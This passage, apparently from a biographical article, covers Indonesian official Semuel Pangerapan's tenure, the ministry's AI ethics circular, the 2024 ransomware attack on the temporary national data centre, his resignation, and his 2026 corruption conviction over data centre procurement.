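These aims are broad enough that a company could agree with all of them without changing much. The circular also can't force companies to comply, because circulars contain no sanctions and stand outside Indonesia's formal hierarchy of laws, as Nandini explains in *Telaah Untuk Pertanyaan Regulasi Kecerdasan Artifisial*, a reply from the ministry's legal bureau to a student's questions. The ministry chose a circular because it could issue one faster than binding rules. At the launch, Budi Arie called it a bridge to a fuller law and said the ministry would deal with violations under existing laws until then, according to VOI's *After The SE, Kominfo Working On AI Regulations That Are Legally Binding*.

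The deputy minister, Nezar Patria, did much of the public explaining. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the ministry's magazine Kominfo Next, he said that the government had used UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics as a reference. He also described a consultation with interested groups on 27 November, only about three weeks before the circular came out. ELSAM's director, Wahyudi Djafar, later welcomed starting with ethics and moving on to policy and standards, according to VOI's *Kominfo Is Investigating The Preparation Of AI Regulations* (2024).

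Semuel's part in the circular is much less clear. ANTARA and VOI quote the minister and his deputy on it, but not Semuel. The best evidence linking it to his directorate general is the lecture slides in *Internet dan AI* (Kuntarto, 2024). Kuntarto headed a "Digital Economy, Game and AI Governance Team" in Aptika's governance directorate. The slides present the circular as ministry policy without naming its drafters. Aptika may well have worked on it, since AI governance was part of its job by 2024, but this is not enough to credit Semuel with the text or with any particular view of AI.

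The ministry's plans for stronger rules changed several times. In December 2023, Budi Arie spoke of taking a law to parliament after the 2024 election. A month later, Nezar said the ministry was starting work on a ministerial regulation. By the time of Nandini's reply, the plan was for presidential regulations.

Indonesia's binding rules on AI come from general laws, chiefly the ITE Law, the PDP Law and the Copyright Law. Two presidential regulations on AI, one setting out a national roadmap for 2026 to 2029 and one on ethics, were still in draft when Nandini wrote in 2025 or early 2026.

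## The national data centre, his resignation and his conviction

Government Regulation 71 required public bodies to keep their data in Indonesia. An earlier rule, Presidential Regulation 95 of 2018 on electronic government, was meant to bring that data together. Ministries and local governments had mostly built their own server rooms. Kominfo counted about 2,700 of them and said only about 3 per cent met international standards. Sharing facilities would save each agency from buying and maintaining its own equipment, and would make it easier for agencies to use each other's data. It also meant that a failure in one building could stop hundreds of agencies at once.

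The 2018 regulation was meant to limit this risk. It required agencies to use a shared national data centre, which had to meet national or international standards and satisfy the communications minister and the National Cyber and Crypto Agency (BSSN), the body responsible for government cybersecurity. The regulation also treated the availability of data as part of security, to be guaranteed through backup and recovery.

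### The temporary centres

A permanent centre would take years to build, so Kominfo rented space and equipment from private and state-owned companies for a Temporary National Data Centre (PDNS). It began operating in 2020, when Johnny G. Plate was minister, and cost about Rp 958 billion, according to The Star's *Former Indonesian communications ministry officials jailed in data centre graft case* (2026). More than 400 government agencies stored data there while the government built the permanent centre in Bekasi, east of Jakarta.

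By 2024 there were two main sites. PT Aplikanusa Lintasarta, a subsidiary of the telecoms group Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, ran the one at Serpong, near Jakarta. Telkomsigma, part of the state-owned operator Telkom, ran the other, PDNS 2, in Surabaya. A third site on the island of Batam held backups. Kominfo was the contractors' customer, and Semuel's directorate general was responsible for the service.

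Prosecutors later questioned whether the temporary centres should have existed. Investigators interpreted the 2018 regulation as requiring permanent facilities and said the PDNS did not comply with it, according to Janti's *Jakarta prosecutor arrests ex-communications official in data center graft case* (2025). Renting space while a permanent centre is being built is not obviously improper, and the more serious allegations concerned how officials had awarded the contracts.

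### The attack of June 2024

The attackers used ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that only someone with the right key can open them. Their version, Brain Cipher, was a variant of LockBit 3.0, a widely used ransomware program. The main events were:

- **17 June:** Late in the evening, someone began trying to disable Windows Defender, the security software on the Surabaya servers, according to BSSN's later account.
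- **20 June:** Shortly before 1 a.m., the attackers began installing malicious files, deleting parts of the file system and shutting down services. Immigration systems failed, and long queues formed at airports.
- **24 June:** The government publicly confirmed the ransomware attack and a ransom demand of $8 million, which the communications minister, Budi Arie Setiadi, said it would not pay. Semuel put the number of affected government bodies at 210.
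- **26 June:** The official count of affected bodies reached 282.
- **27 June:** BSSN's head, Hinsa Siburian, told parliament that only about 2 per cent of the data in Surabaya had a backup in Batam.
- **28 June:** President Widodo ordered the state's internal auditor, the Development Finance Comptroller (BPKP), to examine the data centres.
- **3 July:** The attackers released a decryption key without payment and apologised to the Indonesian public.

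Officials were working out which agencies had systems in Surabaya, so the rise from 210 to 282 does not necessarily mean that the ransomware was still spreading. The effects also varied by agency. The immigration service recovered within days by moving its systems to another host, while the education ministry had to ask university scholarship applicants to upload their documents again.

Missing backups were a large part of why the break-in became a national crisis, because agencies without a recent copy of their data elsewhere needed the attackers' key to restore their services. Budi Arie told parliament that Kominfo had offered backup capacity but had let agencies decide whether to use it, and that many had not because of tight budgets. Meutya Hafid, who chaired the parliamentary commission on communications, replied that having no backup was stupidity rather than a problem of governance.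 The government then said it would make backups compulsory.

Budi Arie's explanation left Kominfo partly responsible. Agencies had chosen not to pay for backups, but the ministry had let them put important services in a shared centre without any. The 2018 regulation had already identified backups as the way to keep data available.

It is less clear how the attackers got in. On 1 July Hadi Tjahjanto, the coordinating minister for security, said a forensic examination pointed to a user's handling of a password. If so, the intrusion and the lack of backups were separate failures. Better password practice might have kept the attackers out, and backups would have limited the damage.

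The government was lucky that the attackers released the key, which the ministry said had worked on sample files. By then, however, the disruption had already lasted two weeks.

### The resignation

Semuel announced his resignation at the ministry on Thursday 4 July, the day after the attackers released the key. He said he had resigned orally on 1 July and given Budi Arie the letter on 3 July, according to Antara's *Dirjen Aptika mengundurkan diri bentuk tanggung jawab gangguan PDNS 2*. He had therefore decided to resign before the attackers released the key, but after their demand and the hearing in parliament.

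He said the attack was "technically" his responsibility and that he was taking responsibility for it "morally". He said he had not yet been able to do his job well as the director-general in charge of the government's digital transformation. He also apologised for any shortcomings or missteps during his time in office, as reported in Tempo's *Kominfo's Aptika Director General Resigns After National Data Center Hack* (2024).

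The Indonesian version of Juwita's report gives a "moral failure" within his area of authority as his reason for resigning. The longer quotation in Antara suggests that he was accepting responsibility for a failure in a service he oversaw, not admitting personal wrongdoing. These remarks did not concern bribes or tenders.

Some people welcomed the resignation as an example to others, because senior Indonesian officials seldom leave office over a failure in their department. Others thought Semuel was taking the blame for Budi Arie. The digital rights group SAFEnet had started a petition in late June calling on the minister to resign, and thousands of people had signed it. Budi Arie stayed in office until Widodo's presidency ended in October.

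Both views have some merit. Semuel had run Aptika since before the PDNS existed, whereas Budi Arie had become minister only in July 2023, so Semuel had more to do with how the system developed. But Budi Arie led the ministry and could have made backups compulsory in the eleven months between his appointment and the attack. Semuel took responsibility for his own part in the failure by resigning, but this did not resolve the petition's complaint about the minister.

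Budi Arie appointed Hokky Situngkir, a researcher in complex systems, as the new director-general in August 2024. Meutya Hafid became minister that October under the new president, Prabowo Subianto. The renamed ministry, Komdigi, divided Aptika's old work among several directorates general, so no single official now holds all the powers that Semuel had. The heads of these directorates general took office in January 2025. Alexander Sabar took charge of supervising online content, Mira Tayyiba of government technology, and Edwin Hidayat Abdullah of the digital ecosystem, which includes the digital economy.

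### From the investigation to the arrests

The attack led the Central Jakarta Prosecutor's Office to open an investigation in March 2025 into how the ministry had bought the data centre services. It questioned seven witnesses on 17 and 18 March and planned to question 70 more, according to Antara's *Kejaksaan periksa saksi terkait korupsi pengelolaan pusat data nasional*. The witnesses included Komdigi officials and people involved in procuring and running the centres.

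Prosecutors arrested Semuel on 22 May 2025, almost eleven months after he left office. They also detained Bambang Dwi Anggono, Aptika's former director of informatics application services, and Nova Zanda, the project's procurement officer. The other two suspects were Alfie Asman, a former general manager of Lintasarta, and Pini Panggar Agusti, a former account manager at PT Docotel Teknologi.

At that stage, Janti reported, prosecutors alleged that the suspects had rigged tenders in favour of Lintasarta and Docotel. The officials allegedly dropped some requirements so that the companies could win without meeting the necessary data security standards. The companies then allegedly subcontracted work to others that did not meet the standards either. Prosecutors also suspected Semuel of taking about Rp 11 billion in bribes.

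### The verdict of 10 March 2026

The Jakarta Corruption Court found all five defendants guilty. The table gives their prison terms as The Star reported them.

| Defendant | Former position | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Semuel Abrijani Pangerapan | Director-general, Aptika | 6 years |
| Bambang Dwi Anggono | Director of informatics application services, Aptika | 9 years |
| Nova Zanda | Procurement officer for the project | 5 years |
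| Alfie Asman | General manager, Lintasarta | 6 years |
| Pini Panggar Agusti | Account manager, Docotel | 6 years |

The court also fined Semuel and Bambang Rp 500 million each (about $30,000), with a further 140 days in jail if they do not pay. It ordered Semuel to pay Rp 6.5 billion in restitution and Bambang Rp 1.5 billion.

Under Indonesia's corruption law, restitution is separate from the fine and cannot exceed what the defendant gained from the offence. This may be why Semuel had to repay more than Bambang despite a shorter prison term, since sentence length also depends on other things, such as the defendant's role. The Rp 6.5 billion he had to repay is well below the Rp 11 billion that prosecutors mentioned at his arrest. The court may have found that he received less than prosecutors first suspected, but published accounts of the verdict do not explain the difference.

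According to The Star, the judges found that the officials had removed requirements from the tender so that Lintasarta could win, although the company did not meet the international safety standard in the original terms. Collusion between Semuel, Bambang and Nova then allowed Lintasarta to win several contracts from 2020 to 2022. The judges found that the company had unlawfully gained about Rp 140.8 billion, and they accepted the same figure, from a BPKP audit, as the loss to the state. This is almost 15 per cent of the reported cost of the whole project.

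The judges also found that the officials had pressured Lintasarta, the company they favoured. Lintasarta had already invested Rp 40 billion in hardware and software when, in 2020, the officials threatened that it would lose the 2021 contract. To keep the work, the judges said, Alfie had to provide Rp 3 billion for Bambang and Semuel. On this account, the temporary arrangement gave the officials leverage, because a supplier that had paid for equipment stood to lose much of its investment if the ministry chose another company the next year.

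These are a trial court's findings. The Star reports the judges' reasoning but not Semuel's answer to the charges, so readers cannot tell from it how strong his defence was or why the judges rejected it.

The sentencing report contradicts itself. It gives the prosecutors' demands as ten years for Semuel and seven for Bambang, and describes the verdict as lighter than both, but Bambang received nine years. The most likely explanation is that someone transposed the demands. If prosecutors had asked for seven years for Semuel and ten for Bambang, each man would have received one year less than the demand. Swapping the two sentences would also remove the contradiction, but a photo caption in The Jakarta Post's *Ex-communications ministry officials jailed in data center graft case* (2026) repeats that Semuel received six years. The Star republished that newspaper's article, so the two reports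 do not confirm each other.

### Procurement and the security failure

The ransomware attack led to the investigation that produced the verdict, but The Star reports no finding by the judges that the rigged tender caused the attack. The court convicted Semuel of corruption in procurement, not of letting hackers into a data centre or failing to make backups.

The details also make it hard to assume a direct link. The contracts that the judges said Lintasarta won through collusion date from 2020 to 2022. The 2024 attack struck the Surabaya site, which Telkomsigma ran. To connect the contracts to the attack, one would need to show that the missing tender requirements affected the Surabaya site, and that meeting them would have stopped the attackers or preserved the data.

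A weaker connection is plausible. Officials who lower security requirements to help a supplier may well neglect security in other ways, and a properly run tender might have produced a safer system. But it would not by itself have made agencies pay for backups, and rigged contracts do not explain how the attackers got access.

The security failure also led to a lawsuit, filed in the Jakarta State Administrative Court on 2 August 2024, seven months before prosecutors opened the corruption case. The judgment, PTUN Jakarta (2024), describes the claim as a challenge to the defendant's alleged failure to improve the security of the national data centre and to run a reliable centre that met standards. Like the earlier suit over the Papua shutdown, this was an administrative case, separate from any criminal charge.

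When the corruption court gave its verdict, the prosecutors and all five defendants said they would consider whether to appeal. An Indonesian criminal conviction becomes final only when the time for appeal has passed or the higher courts have ruled. The reports of March 2026 therefore show that the trial court convicted Semuel and sentenced him to six years, but not that the conviction or sentence is final.
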